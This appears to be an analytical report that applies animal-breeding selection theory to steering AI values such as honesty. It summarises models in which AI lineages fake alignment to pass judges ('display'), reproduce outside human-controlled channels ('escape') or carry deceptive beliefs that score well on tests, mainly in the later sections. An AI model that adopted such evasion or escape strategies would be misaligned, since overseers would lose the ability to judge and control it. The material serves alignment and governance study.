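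An auditor who has only pass-or-fail results can still estimate realized heritability. *Leveraging low-cost short-read sequencing*, a genetics review, notes that breeders need two proportions, the share of parents above a threshold and the share of offspring above it, provided they breed from every parent above the threshold. Suppose 20% of candidate models pass an honesty audit, and 30% of the successors built from them pass. If scores follow a bell curve with a constant spread, the mean has risen by 0.32 standard deviations. The models that passed averaged 1.40 standard deviations above the mean of all candidates (the selection differential), so the realized heritability is 0.32 divided by 1.40, or about 0.23. A training push would inflate this figure too, so the auditor would also need the pass rate of a control line.

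Falconer ran the same selection experiment on six groups of mice from one strain, and the results varied widely. From each group he bred a line selected for high weight, a line selected for low weight and an unselected control. After ten generations, realized heritability averaged 40% for upward selection and 33% for downward selection, but individual lines ranged from 25% to 46% upwards and from 16% to 50% downwards. One group hardly responded to downward selection. Falconer attributed the variation mainly to random drift, the chance changes that occur in small breeding groups, and warned that a single experiment of this size could be very misleading.

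Heritability is harder to estimate in flagship models than in Falconer's mice. A developer that has built ten flagship models, each from the one before, has only nine parent–successor pairs and no repeat of the sequence to compare them with. The pairs aren't independent either, since one change in training methods can shift several models in a row. Pooling pairs from different companies gives a larger sample but brings back the problem of companies A and B, where the slope across companies was nearly 1 and the slope within each was zero. Developers can afford control lines and repeated runs with small models, but the heritability they measure may not apply to flagship models.

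## How strong and accurate selection must be to outweigh the market

Heritability is hard to estimate, but it often isn't needed to predict whether a value will rise or fall. The direction depends on whether steering produces a larger selection differential than the opposing one from buyers, users and investors. The worked examples below are this report's own calculations, which apply standard breeding formulas to illustrative inputs, not measurements of real models.

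### The break-even condition

Suppose a regulator approves some candidate models, and buyers then spend more on some of the approved models than on others. A model's weight w in the next generation is a regulator's factor, 1 + a, times a buyers' factor, 1 + b, where a and b differ between models and average zero. Multiplying out gives w = 1 + a + b + ab. If both kinds of selection are weak, ab is small enough to ignore, so the covariance of w with the value score is the sum of the regulator's selection differential (the covariance of a with the score) and the buyers' (the covariance of b with the score).

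Steering contributes iρσ. If m is the size of the opposing market differential in standard deviations, buyers contribute −mσ, and the breeder's equation becomes:

R = h²(iρσ − mσ)

The value therefore rises whenever:

iρ > m

Heritability multiplies both selection differentials, so it doesn't affect whether selection outweighs the market, but it does affect how fast the mean changes. With a net differential of 0.4σ, the mean rises by one standard deviation in five generations if heritability is 0.5, and in 25 if it is 0.1. Both figures assume that new variation replaces what selection removes. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* warns that selection among clones uses up variation very quickly, and models fine-tuned from a single parent may have the same problem.

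The condition depends on these assumptions:

- Value scores follow a bell curve among the candidates, and their relationship with the selector's measure is linear.
- Regulators and buyers choose among the same candidates, and how well a model sells doesn't depend on which rivals are on the market.
- Both kinds of selection are weak.
- Successors inherit the same share of a parent's advantage whether the regulator or the buyers favoured that parent.
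- There is no training push (δ = 0).
- Developers don't tune their candidates to the test, so its accuracy stays the same once approval depends on it.
- There are enough candidates for averages to be good predictions.

The assumption about inheritance can fail even in fruit flies. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* uses estimates for bristle number in which the regression slope for sons was 0.39 on their mothers but only 0.13 on their fathers. If a breeder chooses fathers with two more bristles than average and mothers with one fewer, the parents average half a bristle above the population, but the predicted change in their sons is (0.13 × 2) − (0.39 × 1) = −0.13 bristles. The same can happen to a model that takes its weights from a parent the auditor preferred and its training answers from one that buyers preferred.

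A training push δ also makes the condition depend on heritability again, because the value then rises only if h²(iρσ − mσ) + δ is positive. If the net differential is 0.4σ and the push is −0.1σ, the value rises by 0.1σ per generation at a heritability of 0.5 but falls by 0.06σ at a heritability of 0.1.

### A release gate

Suppose a regulator tests every candidate model for a value such as honesty and lets only the top 20% go on sale. The selection intensity of this release gate is 1.40. If the test has an accuracy of 0.5, the approved models average 1.40 × 0.5 = 0.70σ above all candidates on that value.

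Buyers prefer less honest models, and without the gate their choices would shift mean honesty by −0.4σ. This would happen, for example, if a model one standard deviation more honest than another received a third less weight, wherever the two models were on the scale.

Adding the two differentials gives +0.30σ, but keeping a fifth of the candidates is not weak selection. The approved models differ less in honesty than the full set, so buyers have less to choose between. When a selector keeps everything above a cut-off, the variance of the value score shrinks to:

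σ²[1 − ρ²i(i − t)]

Here t is the cut-off in standard deviations, which is 0.84 for the top 20%. The product i(i − t) is then 0.78, and multiplying it by ρ² = 0.25 gives about 0.20, so the gate removes about 20% of the variance. The market differential equals the variance times the slope of relative weight on the value score, so it also shrinks by about 20%, from −0.4σ to about −0.32σ. The net differential is 0.70 − 0.32 = +0.38σ.

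The same steps give the result for other accuracies:

| Accuracy of the test (ρ) | Gate's differential | Market's differential among approved models | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.14σ | −0.40σ | −0.26σ |
| 0.27 | +0.38σ | −0.38σ | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.70σ | −0.32σ | +0.38σ |
| 0.8 | +1.12σ | −0.20σ | +0.92σ |

Break-even accuracy is thus about 0.27, slightly below the 0.29 from the simple condition. A correlation of 0.27 means the test explains only about 7% of the variance in honesty, but that is enough because the gate rejects four out of five candidates. If buyers' preference were twice as strong, with a differential of −0.8σ before the gate, the test would need an accuracy of about 0.47.

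The market's opposition may also grow as steering succeeds. Geneticists have studied the equivalent in animals bred for a trait that reduces their fertility. Nicholas (1974), in *Studies on Artificial and Natural Selection*, recounts that poultry breeders selected for longer shanks until the shanks stopped getting longer, partly because the eggs of long-shanked hens hatched less often. But pigs selected on backfat for 13 generations showed no consistent change in fitness.

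Buyers might accept a slightly blunter chatbot but dislike a very blunt one. Suppose the opposing differential among approved models grows by 0.2σ for every standard deviation that average honesty rises above the level buyers like best. At 3.5 standard deviations above that level, it would cancel the gate's 0.70σ, and honesty would stop rising even though the regulator was still rejecting 80% of candidates. In one of Nicholas's models, breeders can get past such a plateau by selecting harder, provided the population still produces surplus offspring. Similarly, a regulator would need developers to submit enough candidates for it to reject a larger share.

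### More candidates or a better test

A developer can strengthen selection by training more candidates or by measuring them better. When it keeps only the best of n candidates, the selection intensity is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a bell curve. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the exact integral for any rank, which for the top candidate is:

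i = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The intensity is about 1.54 for ten candidates, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. The developer needs close to 600 candidates to double the intensity for ten.

Doubling the accuracy also doubles the steering differential, because the response depends linearly on accuracy. *Genetic change of multiple traits* (van der Werf, 2005) makes this point for animal breeding. The net effect can more than double, since the opposition from buyers doesn't grow. With a perfect test, the release gate's net differential would rise from +0.38σ to about +1.31σ. With the original test, no affordable number of extra candidates would achieve this. Even releasing only the top 1% would give a steering differential of 1.33σ before subtracting the market's.

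The simplest way to raise accuracy is to repeat the test and average the results. Breeders call the correlation between repeated measurements of the same animal the repeatability, r. Averaging k measurements multiplies the accuracy by:

√(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

If all the error in the gate's test is random noise, an accuracy of 0.5 corresponds to a repeatability of 0.25. Four runs would then raise the accuracy to 0.76.

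Testing the same candidate repeatedly uses up test runs that could have gone to other candidates. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* describes a breeder who can take 500 measurements and must keep 50 parents. Measuring 500 animals once allows a selection intensity of 1.75, while measuring 100 animals five times allows only 0.79. At a repeatability of 0.2, five measurements make selection 1.67 times as accurate, but the response would still be about a quarter smaller because of the lower intensity.

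An AI developer often needs only one parent, which changes the answer. Suppose it can do 50 test runs, the repeatability is again 0.2, and all the error is noise. Testing 50 variants once gives a differential of about 1.01σ, while testing ten variants five times gives 1.15σ and requires training 40 fewer models. Testing five variants ten times gives only 0.98σ, so with a fixed number of runs, too much repetition lowers the differential.

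Averaging removes only errors that vary from run to run. If a test meant to measure honesty actually measures politeness, and the two correlate at 0.3, running it a thousand times cannot raise its accuracy above 0.3. The developer needs a different kind of test, or information from related models. Animal breeders rely heavily on records from relatives. In van der Werf's figures for a trait with a heritability of 0.1, an animal's own record has an accuracy of 0.32, and adding records from five full siblings and ten half-siblings raises it to 0.43. The average of 100 offspring gives 0.85. A developer could similarly test several successors of a candidate before choosing it as a parent, but training them would cost far more than another round of tests.

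### When capability counts too

No company releases a model for its honesty alone. When breeders select parents on trait 1, the change in a correlated trait 2 is the correlated response:

CR = i · h₁ · r_g · σ_A2

Here h₁ is the square root of trait 1's heritability, σ_A2 is the standard deviation of breeding values for trait 2, and r_g is the genetic correlation, the correlation between the parts of the two traits that parents pass on. In Van der Werf's cattle example, weight at weaning and daily feed intake have a genetic correlation of 0.5. Farmers want heavier cattle that eat less, so the correlation works against them.

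| Basis of selection (i = 1) | Change in weight | Change in daily feed intake |
|---|---|---|
| Weight only | +6.80 kg | +0.32 kg |
| Low feed intake only | −2.68 kg | −0.50 kg |
| Index valuing a kilo of weight at 1 and a kilo of daily feed at −4 | +6.68 kg | +0.28 kg |

Even when breeders penalize a kilo of feed four times as much as they reward a kilo of body weight, selection still raises feed intake. Body weight varies much more than intake, so most of the available profit comes from heavier animals, which also tend to eat more. A release policy can likewise reward honesty and still lower it, if capability varies more than honesty in the units the developer cares about and the two are negatively correlated.

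The last row uses a selection index, which scores each animal by a weighted sum of its measurements. Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, set out what a breeder must know to find the best weights: the relative economic value of each trait, its standard deviation and heritability, and the phenotypic and genetic correlations between every pair of traits. In van der Werf's notation the solution is:

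b = P⁻¹Gv

The vector b contains the weights. P contains the variances and covariances of the measurements, G the covariances between the measurements and the breeding values, and v the value of one unit of each trait. The formula gives more weight to informative measurements, even of traits nobody cares about. In another of van der Werf's examples, the farmer wants only heavier cattle, but the best index still gives feed intake a positive weight because heavy eaters tend to have genes for growth. Including feed intake raises the expected gain from 6.80 to 6.93 kg. An AI developer could likewise use a second test that is easy to run as a clue to honesty.

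Dairy breeders rank bulls by such indexes, but an AI developer would struggle to supply the numbers an index needs. For ten traits, Hazel's list has 120 numbers, 90 of them correlations. *Multiple Trait Selection* (Beavis and Lamkey, 2021) describes simpler versions. The base index uses the economic values as weights and needs no genetic estimates. Another version ignores the correlations and is nearly as efficient as the full index when those correlations are below 0.30.

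#### How much weight honesty needs

Suppose several developers each train ten variants and release the one that scores highest on an index. The index is the sum of measured capability, with a weight of 1, and measured honesty, with a weight of *a*, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The two traits are uncorrelated, the honesty test has an accuracy of 0.5, and buyers' choices among the released models produce a selection differential of −0.3σ for honesty.

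The correlation between the index and the measured honesty score is a/√(1 + a²). Multiplying this by the test's accuracy gives the correlation between the index and true honesty. The developers therefore offset the buyers when:

1.54 × 0.5 × a/√(1 + a²) = 0.3

Solving for a gives about 0.42, so honesty needs a bit less than half the weight of capability. Including the loss of variance lowers this only to 0.41. The developers also give up some capability, because the variant with the highest index is not always the most capable. Their gain in capability is 1/√(1 + a²) of what they would get by ignoring honesty.

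| Accuracy of honesty test | Weight honesty needs, relative to capability | Capability gain given up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 78% |

Below an accuracy of about 0.195, developers could not offset the buyers even if they ignored capability completely. A more accurate test is very useful to a developer that competes on capability, because the developer can achieve the same steering while giving up much less capability.

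A negative correlation between the traits makes steering harder. If measured capability correlates −0.2 with true honesty, developers who choose only for capability produce a selection differential of −0.31σ in honesty before buyers have any effect. A weight of 0.4 on honesty would cancel only the effect of the developers' own choices. Beavis and Lamkey call an index that holds one trait constant in this way a restricted selection index. To offset the buyers' effect as well, developers would have to give honesty a weight of about 0.90, assuming the errors in the honesty test are unrelated to capability.

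Few developers would write down such a weight, but an auditor could estimate it from which models they release. If capability and honesty scores are uncorrelated, the implied weight is the released models' average advantage on the honesty test divided by their average advantage in capability, both in standard deviations. If a company's released models beat its other candidates by 1.4 standard deviations in capability and 0.3 in honesty, the company is acting as if honesty had a weight of about 0.21.

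#### An index or a minimum standard

Under a release gate for honesty, unlike an index, no amount of capability can make up for a failed test. Breeders call such minimum standards independent culling levels, and they are usually less efficient than an index. Suppose a developer with ten variants discards the five that score lowest on honesty, then releases the most capable of the rest. With a test accuracy of 0.5, honesty rises by 0.37 standard deviations and measured capability by 1.16. An index that produced the same gain in honesty would raise measured capability by 1.35 standard deviations, because it can keep a highly capable variant that narrowly misses the honesty cutoff.

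But the index can also keep a variant that falls far short on one trait. With a weight of 0.42 on honesty, a variant two standard deviations below average on honesty beats an average one if it is one standard deviation above average in capability. That may be acceptable for a tendency to flatter. For willingness to help build a weapon, a minimum standard makes more sense, even though it lowers capability somewhat, because the good behaviour of other models doesn't offset the harm from one bad one.

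#### What buyers are really selecting

Correlations between traits can also cause the market to select against honesty indirectly. Suppose buyers don't care about honesty but like short answers, and their choices raise brevity by 0.6 standard deviations. If brevity and honesty correlate at −0.5 because honest models add more caveats, honesty falls by 0.3 standard deviations. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* notes that we can't tell from the sign of a selection differential whether selection acts on that trait directly. A developer who taught honest models to be brief would remove this pressure against honesty without any extra selection.

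Such an indirect effect reaches the next generation only if the inherited parts of the two traits correlate. Suppose some models are both terse and evasive because of their system prompt, the instructions a developer adds to every conversation. Buyers who prefer terse models would make the models in use less honest on average. But if developers write a new prompt for every release, the successors would not inherit the evasiveness, and multiplying the buyers' selection differential by the usual heritability would wrongly predict a decline in honesty.

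### A gate that covers part of the market

A national regulator can't test models sold only abroad, and a company's own release rule doesn't bind its competitors. If a gate covers a fraction c of the market, its contribution to the overall mean is only c times as large, so the simple condition becomes:

c · iρ > m

The gate, with an intensity of 1.40 and an accuracy of 0.5, needs a coverage of at least 57% to offset a market differential of −0.4σ.

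The condition does not account for buyers switching to models outside the gate. Some do, because they prefer less honest models and the approved ones are more honest on average. Suppose the covered developers supply half the market before buyers respond, and the approved models take over the share of the rejected ones. An approved model then receives about 26% less weight on average than a model outside the gate, and the covered developers' share falls from 50% to 43%. The net differential is still +0.38σ among the approved models, but it is −0.4σ outside the gate, so the overall differential is about −0.07σ.

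If we account for switching and the loss of variance, the gate must cover about 59% of the market at the start of a generation to break even, and it covers 51% by the end. If the covered developers begin the next generation with that smaller share, the same gate will no longer be enough. A perfectly accurate test would lower the required coverage to about 36%, so better measurement can partly make up for limited jurisdiction.

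Developers can also use outside models as parents in approved lineages, so a gate would have to cover the models they train on as well as the ones they sell. Otherwise the regulator would choose only one parent, like the plant breeders Walsh describes, who select plants for seed yield after unselected plants have already pollinated them.

### Few candidates and bad luck

All these figures are averages over many choices, but frontier developers make few, so luck can affect their results. Selecting from a small set also lowers the average intensity. Keeping the top fifth of a very large set gives an intensity of 1.40, but keeping the best of five gives only 1.16. Against a market differential of −0.4σ, this raises the simple break-even accuracy from 0.29 to 0.34.

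Any single choice can also go wrong. When a developer picks the best of ten variants with a test accuracy of 0.5, the winner's true score averages 0.77σ above the candidates' mean, with a standard deviation of about 0.91σ. The chosen variant is less honest than the average candidate in roughly one case in five, and falls short of the 0.3σ needed to offset the buyers in the index example in about three in ten. The average gain over ten independent choices, made by different developers or in successive generations, has only about a 5% chance of falling short.

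Van der Werf simulated ten bulls to show how imprecise a single round of selection can be. Ranking them by their parents' estimated breeding values, with an accuracy of 0.45, should have given the top five an average true breeding value of +6.8 kg for weight at 400 days. They averaged about +5 kg. The five included the worst bull, at −23.5 kg, and left out the second best, at +21.3 kg. Since all ten bulls happened to average +3.6 kg, selection added only about 1.5 kg.

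Chance can also decide which lineages survive, for example when a training run fails or a company closes. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel* explains the rule of thumb from population genetics that chance dominates when N_e × s is well below 1, where N_e is the effective number of reproducing individuals and s is one type's proportional advantage. If five lineages supplied nearly all new models, a 4% advantage for honest models would give N_e × s = 0.2, so whether honesty spread would depend mostly on luck. The same applies to a 4% market advantage for dishonest models, so an auditor who saw honesty decline over a few generations could not conclude from that alone that buyers had selected against it.

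## Models in which judges make mistakes and models can evade them

The break-even condition assumed that a test stays accurate once approval depends on it. This is doubtful, because an AI system can win approval by having a value or merely by appearing to have it, and selection on the test favours both. Several theorists have built mathematical models and simulations in which judges make mistakes, and in some of these, AI systems or their developers can evade the judges. The numbers used are mostly invented, so the results show only what follows from the assumptions, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the results.

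### How large a reward must be

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population of AI instances, each a copy that runs on a fixed amount of computing power. An instance can put everything it earns into making more copies (the "self-directed" action) or spend a fraction c of its earnings on a service to humans (the "aligned" action). Instances inherit their lineage's probability of taking the aligned action, and lineages that grow faster become more common. The model doesn't require any AI to plan or want anything.

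Helping humans gives an aligned lineage an advantage in spreading only if humans direct rewards at its instances. If its services make people richer, and people then spend more on AI of every kind, self-directed lineages gain just as much without putting effort into helping.

In the model, humans judge an instance correctly with probability s. They give the instances they judge to be aligned a reward B, measured as a fraction of normal earnings. An aligned instance then ends up with 1 − c + sB on average. A self-directed one, which sometimes gets the reward by mistake, ends up with 1 + (1 − s)B. The aligned instance does at least as well when:

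(2s − 1)B ≥ c

If the service costs 10% of earnings, judges who are right 95% of the time must offer a reward of at least 11%, while judges who are right 60% of the time must offer at least 50%. In a fully aligned population, the more accurate judges would pay out about 10.6% of normal earnings and the less accurate ones 30%. If judges are right only half the time, no reward can favour alignment.

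The factor 2s − 1 has the same role here as the accuracy ρ in the breeder's equation. If half the instances are aligned, 2s − 1 equals the correlation between the verdict and the truth. Lo and Zhao compare their rule to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping evolves if the benefit times the relatedness of helper and recipient exceeds the cost. In their rule, accurate judging takes the place of relatedness.

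Alignment can survive as insurance even when rewards are too small to make up for the growth it sacrifices. A failure in shared weights or infrastructure sometimes hits every instance of a lineage at once, and the instances survive only if somebody restores them. If humans prefer to restore aligned instances, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run contains both aligned and unaligned ones. For a lineage that faces perfect judges, gets no rewards and can't restore itself, the aligned share is the probability of a failure divided by the fraction by which alignment reduces growth. A 2% failure rate and a 10% reduction in growth give an aligned share of 20%.

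This insurance is fragile. In the same example, judges who are right 95% of the time sustain an aligned share of about 15%, and the share is zero below about 86% accuracy. Even with perfect judges, the share is zero once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can. The mixture also depends on instances acting independently. If all the instances of a lineage act together, selection favours either full alignment or none.

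Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from wide ranges to see how often selection would favour enough alignment to keep the human population from shrinking as AI became abundant. It did so in 2.4% of the combinations without rewards and in 36.4% with a reward of 20% of normal earnings. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes, since nobody has measured the parameters. The comparison still suggests that regular rewards support alignment far better than help after rare disasters does.

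Humans may also reward different things at different times. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses a similar model in which instances either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. When humans reward following the rule, instances that put the task first leave no copies. If instances that follow the rule also leave no copies when humans reward completing the task, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run follows the rule exactly as often as humans reward doing so. For example, if humans reward following the rule 80% of the time, that lineage would break it 20% of the time.

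### Why a penalty can be too harsh

While humans still decide which models run, they can penalize the ones that fail a test, for instance by limiting their deployment or computing power. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty π, the fraction of its copies that an instance loses when judges classify it as self-directed. Judges misclassify honest candidates of either kind at a rate ε. Four inherited types compete, and their growth is measured here relative to a self-directed type that nobody penalizes:

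- The self-directed type pays nothing for alignment and usually gets the penalty. It grows by 1 − (1 − ε)π.
- The compliant type pays the cost c of alignment and sometimes gets the penalty by mistake. It grows by (1 − c)(1 − επ).
- The display type is self-directed but pays a cost c_D to make judges classify it as aligned. It grows by 1 − c_D.
- The escape type pays a cost c_E to reproduce outside the channels that humans control. It grows by 1 − c_E.

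Comparing these expressions gives a lower and an upper limit on the penalty. The compliant type outgrows all the others only if:

c/(1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (min{c_D, c_E} − c)/(ε(1 − c))

In Lo and Zhao's example, alignment costs 0.10, display 0.15 and escape 0.20, and the error rate is 0.10. The lower limit is 0.10/0.81, or about 0.123, and the upper limit is 0.05/0.09, or about 0.556. They calculate growth for three penalties:

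| Type | Growth at π = 0.1 | Growth at π = 0.3 | Growth at π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Compliant | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Display | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Escape | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fastest-growing | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

A mild penalty is a smaller disadvantage than alignment, so selection still favors self-direction. A harsh penalty eliminates the self-directed type but also hurts the compliant type whenever judges penalize it by mistake. The display type then wins because it has only a fixed disadvantage and avoids the penalty. If judges never penalized compliant models by mistake, there would be no upper limit on the penalties that favor compliance.

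The window narrows as judges get worse. With the other costs unchanged, the formulas give:

| Error rate (ε) | Lowest penalty that works | Highest penalty that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | No limit, even a complete ban works |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | None | None |

The window closes at an error rate of about 0.27, where both limits are about 0.21. Above that rate, no penalty makes compliance the fastest-growing type, so a regulator can't make up for poor tests by being stricter, even though the break-even condition suggests it could.

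The regulator can also widen the window by raising the cost of evasion. If display cost 0.20 instead of 0.15, the window would stay open up to an error rate of about 0.36. If it cost 0.11, barely more than real alignment, the window would close at about 0.09. If display cost less than alignment, no penalty would work at any error rate.

Even inside the window, compliance may spread slowly. At a penalty of 0.3, the compliant type grows only about 2.7% faster per generation than the display type. If it started at 1% of the population and the display type made up the rest, it would need about 170 generations to reach half. Lo and Zhao assume that an AI generation lasts between three months and a year, so this would take more than 40 years. The compliant type's lead over the next-fastest-growing type is largest at a penalty of about 0.17, near the bottom of the window, and even there the same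 increase would take about 114 generations.

In this part, Lo and Zhao leave out rewards and shared failures and keep all costs fixed. The cost of display might fall as models become more capable, or rise as auditors learn to recognise it. They also leave out the companies that develop and deploy the models. A company that found a display model among its candidates could discard the whole training recipe, which might work much faster than differences in growth.

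### After control ends

Penalties work only while humans control which models get copied. If the display type has taken over the population by the time that control ends, the models look aligned but aren't. Lo and Zhao assume that display helps models pass the tests for deployment but doesn't deceive humans in the later observations on which they base their rewards, so people can discover the problem even if the models' behaviour doesn't change when control ends.

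If the compliant type has prevailed, whether it lasts depends on the rewards that remain. Without rewards, and with humans restoring all instances alike, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances is multiplied by 1 − c in every generation without a shared failure. In Lo and Zhao's example, c is 0.05 and a human generation spans 50 AI generations, so after one human generation without a shared failure the ratio falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, of its starting value. If aligned instances initially outnumbered self-directed ones nine to one, self-directed instances would then be in the majority.

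The decline is slower if humans still favour aligned models when they restore instances after a failure. Lo and Zhao simulated this by applying a penalty of 0.3 and a reward of 0.10 for 40 AI generations to select for alignment, then removing both. In the three settings they tried, the aligned share averaged at least 0.87 over the next 50 generations. The long-run shares were 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20, and the population typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to get close to them. An auditor who checked the population soon after the controls ended would therefore see little sign of the eventual decline.

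A regulator could slow the decline by removing every self-directed lineage before giving up control. Selection can only favour types that exist, so the population would settle on the least aligned lineage left. This protection would last until new training produced another self-directed variant. Starting accurate rewards before the controls end also helps, because aligned lineages that have become rare take a long time to recover.

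People could lose control of AI without deciding to give it up. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that people can impose penalties only to the extent that they can manage without AI. Independent people have 30% fewer offspring in normal times, but only they have offspring when AI fails. If alignment puts an AI at a disadvantage of 0.20 and a fully independent population could impose a penalty of 0.50, at least 40% of people must stay independent for compliance to beat self-direction. Natural selection maintains that share only if AI fails in at least 12% of human generations. In this model, more reliable AI leaves fewer people independent, which makes AI harder to control.

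This assumes that independence is an inherited human trait, which would take centuries to change. A government could instead pay some people to keep the necessary skills, as countries pay for armies in peacetime. Lo and Zhao themselves suggest that control may need institutions that preserve more independence than individuals would choose.

### Stronger selection or better judges

A regulator with a limited budget may have to choose between rejecting more models and testing them better. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) varies the strength of selection and the accuracy of the judges separately. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", meaning any pieces of information that affect its behaviour. Every belief has an alignment signal, which counts towards the model's test score, and a true value, which represents the belief's effect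 on the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive but its true value is negative.

The correlation between signal and true value is ρ, so it measures how accurate the test is across beliefs. The strength of selection is β. A model with test score F becomes a parent with a probability proportional to e^(βF), which means that a high β gives nearly all successors to the top scorers. In the simplest version, successors are exact copies of their parents. Eicher ran each setting 50 times with different random seeds:

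| What Eicher varied | Final true value | Final share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of selection (β) | Between 0.174 and 0.227 | Between 19% and 21% |
| Accuracy (ρ), from 0 to 1 | From −0.03 to 0.40 | From 35% to 0% |

Accuracy greatly affected the true value, but the strength of selection hardly did. With an accuracy of zero, selection even increased the share of deceptive beliefs, from a quarter to about 35%. Someone who looked only at test scores would have noticed neither effect of accuracy, because the final scores stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 whatever ρ was.

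The result is consistent with the breeder's equation, in which doubling the selection intensity has the same effect as doubling the accuracy. The equation predicts the change in one generation, while Eicher measured where the population ended up. When successors are exact copies, selection can only choose among the models that were there at the start, and it has no further effect once one of them has replaced the rest. A high β makes this happen sooner, but the accuracy determines how good the winning model is.

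Strength of selection matters more when new variants keep appearing. Eicher added mutation by randomly replacing some of the beliefs that successors inherit, and drew the beliefs from three groups: good ones, fairly neutral ones and deceptive ones that score as well as the good ones. At the highest β, mutation raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96. With mutation, stronger selection improved the models' test scores but slightly lowered their true value, from −0.058 to −0.083.

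Even when only 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive group, about 32% of the beliefs in the final models were deceptive. Eicher calls this troubling, but part of the gap probably comes from how deceptive beliefs were counted. The final figure includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, including some from the neutral group.

The last set of simulations compared several changes to the testing against a baseline. In one, the evaluators rewrote the test to target deceptive beliefs that had become common. In another, the correlation between signal and true value gradually rose, as it might if auditors developed better methods.

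| Change from baseline | True value | Share of deceptive beliefs | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the test | −0.060 | No clear result reported | No significant change |
| Improving the evaluators | +0.048, not quite significant | −0.044 | −0.101 |
| Both, plus mutation | +0.122 | −0.087 | No significant change |

Only the combination improved true value and reduced deception without lowering the test score. Eicher regards a lower score as an economic cost, because high-scoring models attract more use. The paper's conclusion describes improvements on all three measures, but the test score in the combined simulation was no higher than in the baseline.

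Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. Better evaluators and a changing test might have been enough without mutation. The simulated evaluators also have an advantage over real auditors, since they can find out which common beliefs are deceptive and write questions about them.

A belief's true value never affects how many successors a model has, so the simulation leaves out the market. Customers don't abandon harmful models, and disasters don't remove them. The simulation also treats beliefs as independent, so a model can't use one belief to decide when to act on another. Deceptive beliefs carry no extra penalty, unlike Lo and Zhao's display type.

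### Developers who cut corners

Selection also acts on developers, since companies tend to imitate successful rivals. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers to build the first powerful AI. Safe developers spend resources on precautions and advance at normal speed. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and advance k times as fast, but with probability d they suffer a disaster and lose everything they have gained.

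If the prize for winning is large, the other costs and income hardly matter. The average gains per unit of time, as fractions of the prize, are then:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − d)k | (1 − d)k/2 |

Two safe developers gain more than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is greater than (1 − d)k/2, which means d > 1 − 1/k. But developers copy whoever does better against the mix of rivals they meet, so in a large population, imitation favours safety only if a safe developer's payoffs against a safe rival and an unsafe one add up to more than an unsafe developer's. This requires d > 1 − 1/(3k).

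When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When the risk of disaster is between them, all developers would be better off if everyone developed safely, but imitation leads them all to develop unsafely. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that regulation is useful only there. Above 0.78, developers choose safety anyway. Below 0.33, unsafe development is the better outcome for society in the model, and rules against it are over-regulation.

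A 30% risk of disaster is acceptable in this model only because "society" consists of the developers. They lose their gains in a disaster, and nobody else is harmed. Han and colleagues also analyse disasters that hurt the other developers in the race, but they leave out harm to people outside it. A regulator who cares about the public would want safe development even at much lower risks.

The model also includes a chance that others discover unsafe behaviour, in which case the developer loses its income for that round. In a short race for a huge prize, this makes almost no difference, because one round's income is trivial compared with the prize. In a long race, where developers earn most of their income from current products, it matters a great deal. Even frequent detection can therefore fail to deter unsafe behaviour if the penalty doesn't affect what developers are competing for.

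Punishment that slows a developer down does affect the prize. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe developers can slow unsafe rivals, for instance by reporting them or refusing to share knowledge, but this slows the punishers too. If punisher and rival lose the same amount of speed, and that loss stops the rival completely, punishers beat unsafe developers throughout the dilemma zone. Punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses unsafe development where, under the model's assumptions, the risk is worth taking.

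Safe developers can instead help each other go faster. In one example, unsafe development is again 1.5 times as fast, and help speeds up the recipient by 3 units but slows the helper by 1.5. Helpers then beat unsafe developers when the risk is above about 0.44, down from 0.78. Helpers remain rare because other safe developers accept help without giving any, but helpers still make it easier for safety to spread. Rewarding safety this way doesn't cause over-regulation in this model, so Han and colleagues prefer rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is known to be high.

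### Paying the regulators

In Lo and Zhao's model, people who check AI behaviour carefully bear the burden of doing so, while everyone benefits. If the benefits are shared equally, the careful people have fewer descendants and eventually disappear. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a similar problem among private companies that a government licenses to inspect AI developers. An inspector can invest in good tests, which catch 60% of unsafe developers, or save the money and catch none.

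In the model, paying inspectors a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch fails, though it seems efficient. Developers can see how good their inspector is and behave safely if it is good. The good inspector then catches nobody and earns no bounties, so it stops investing, and the developers go back to behaving unsafely.

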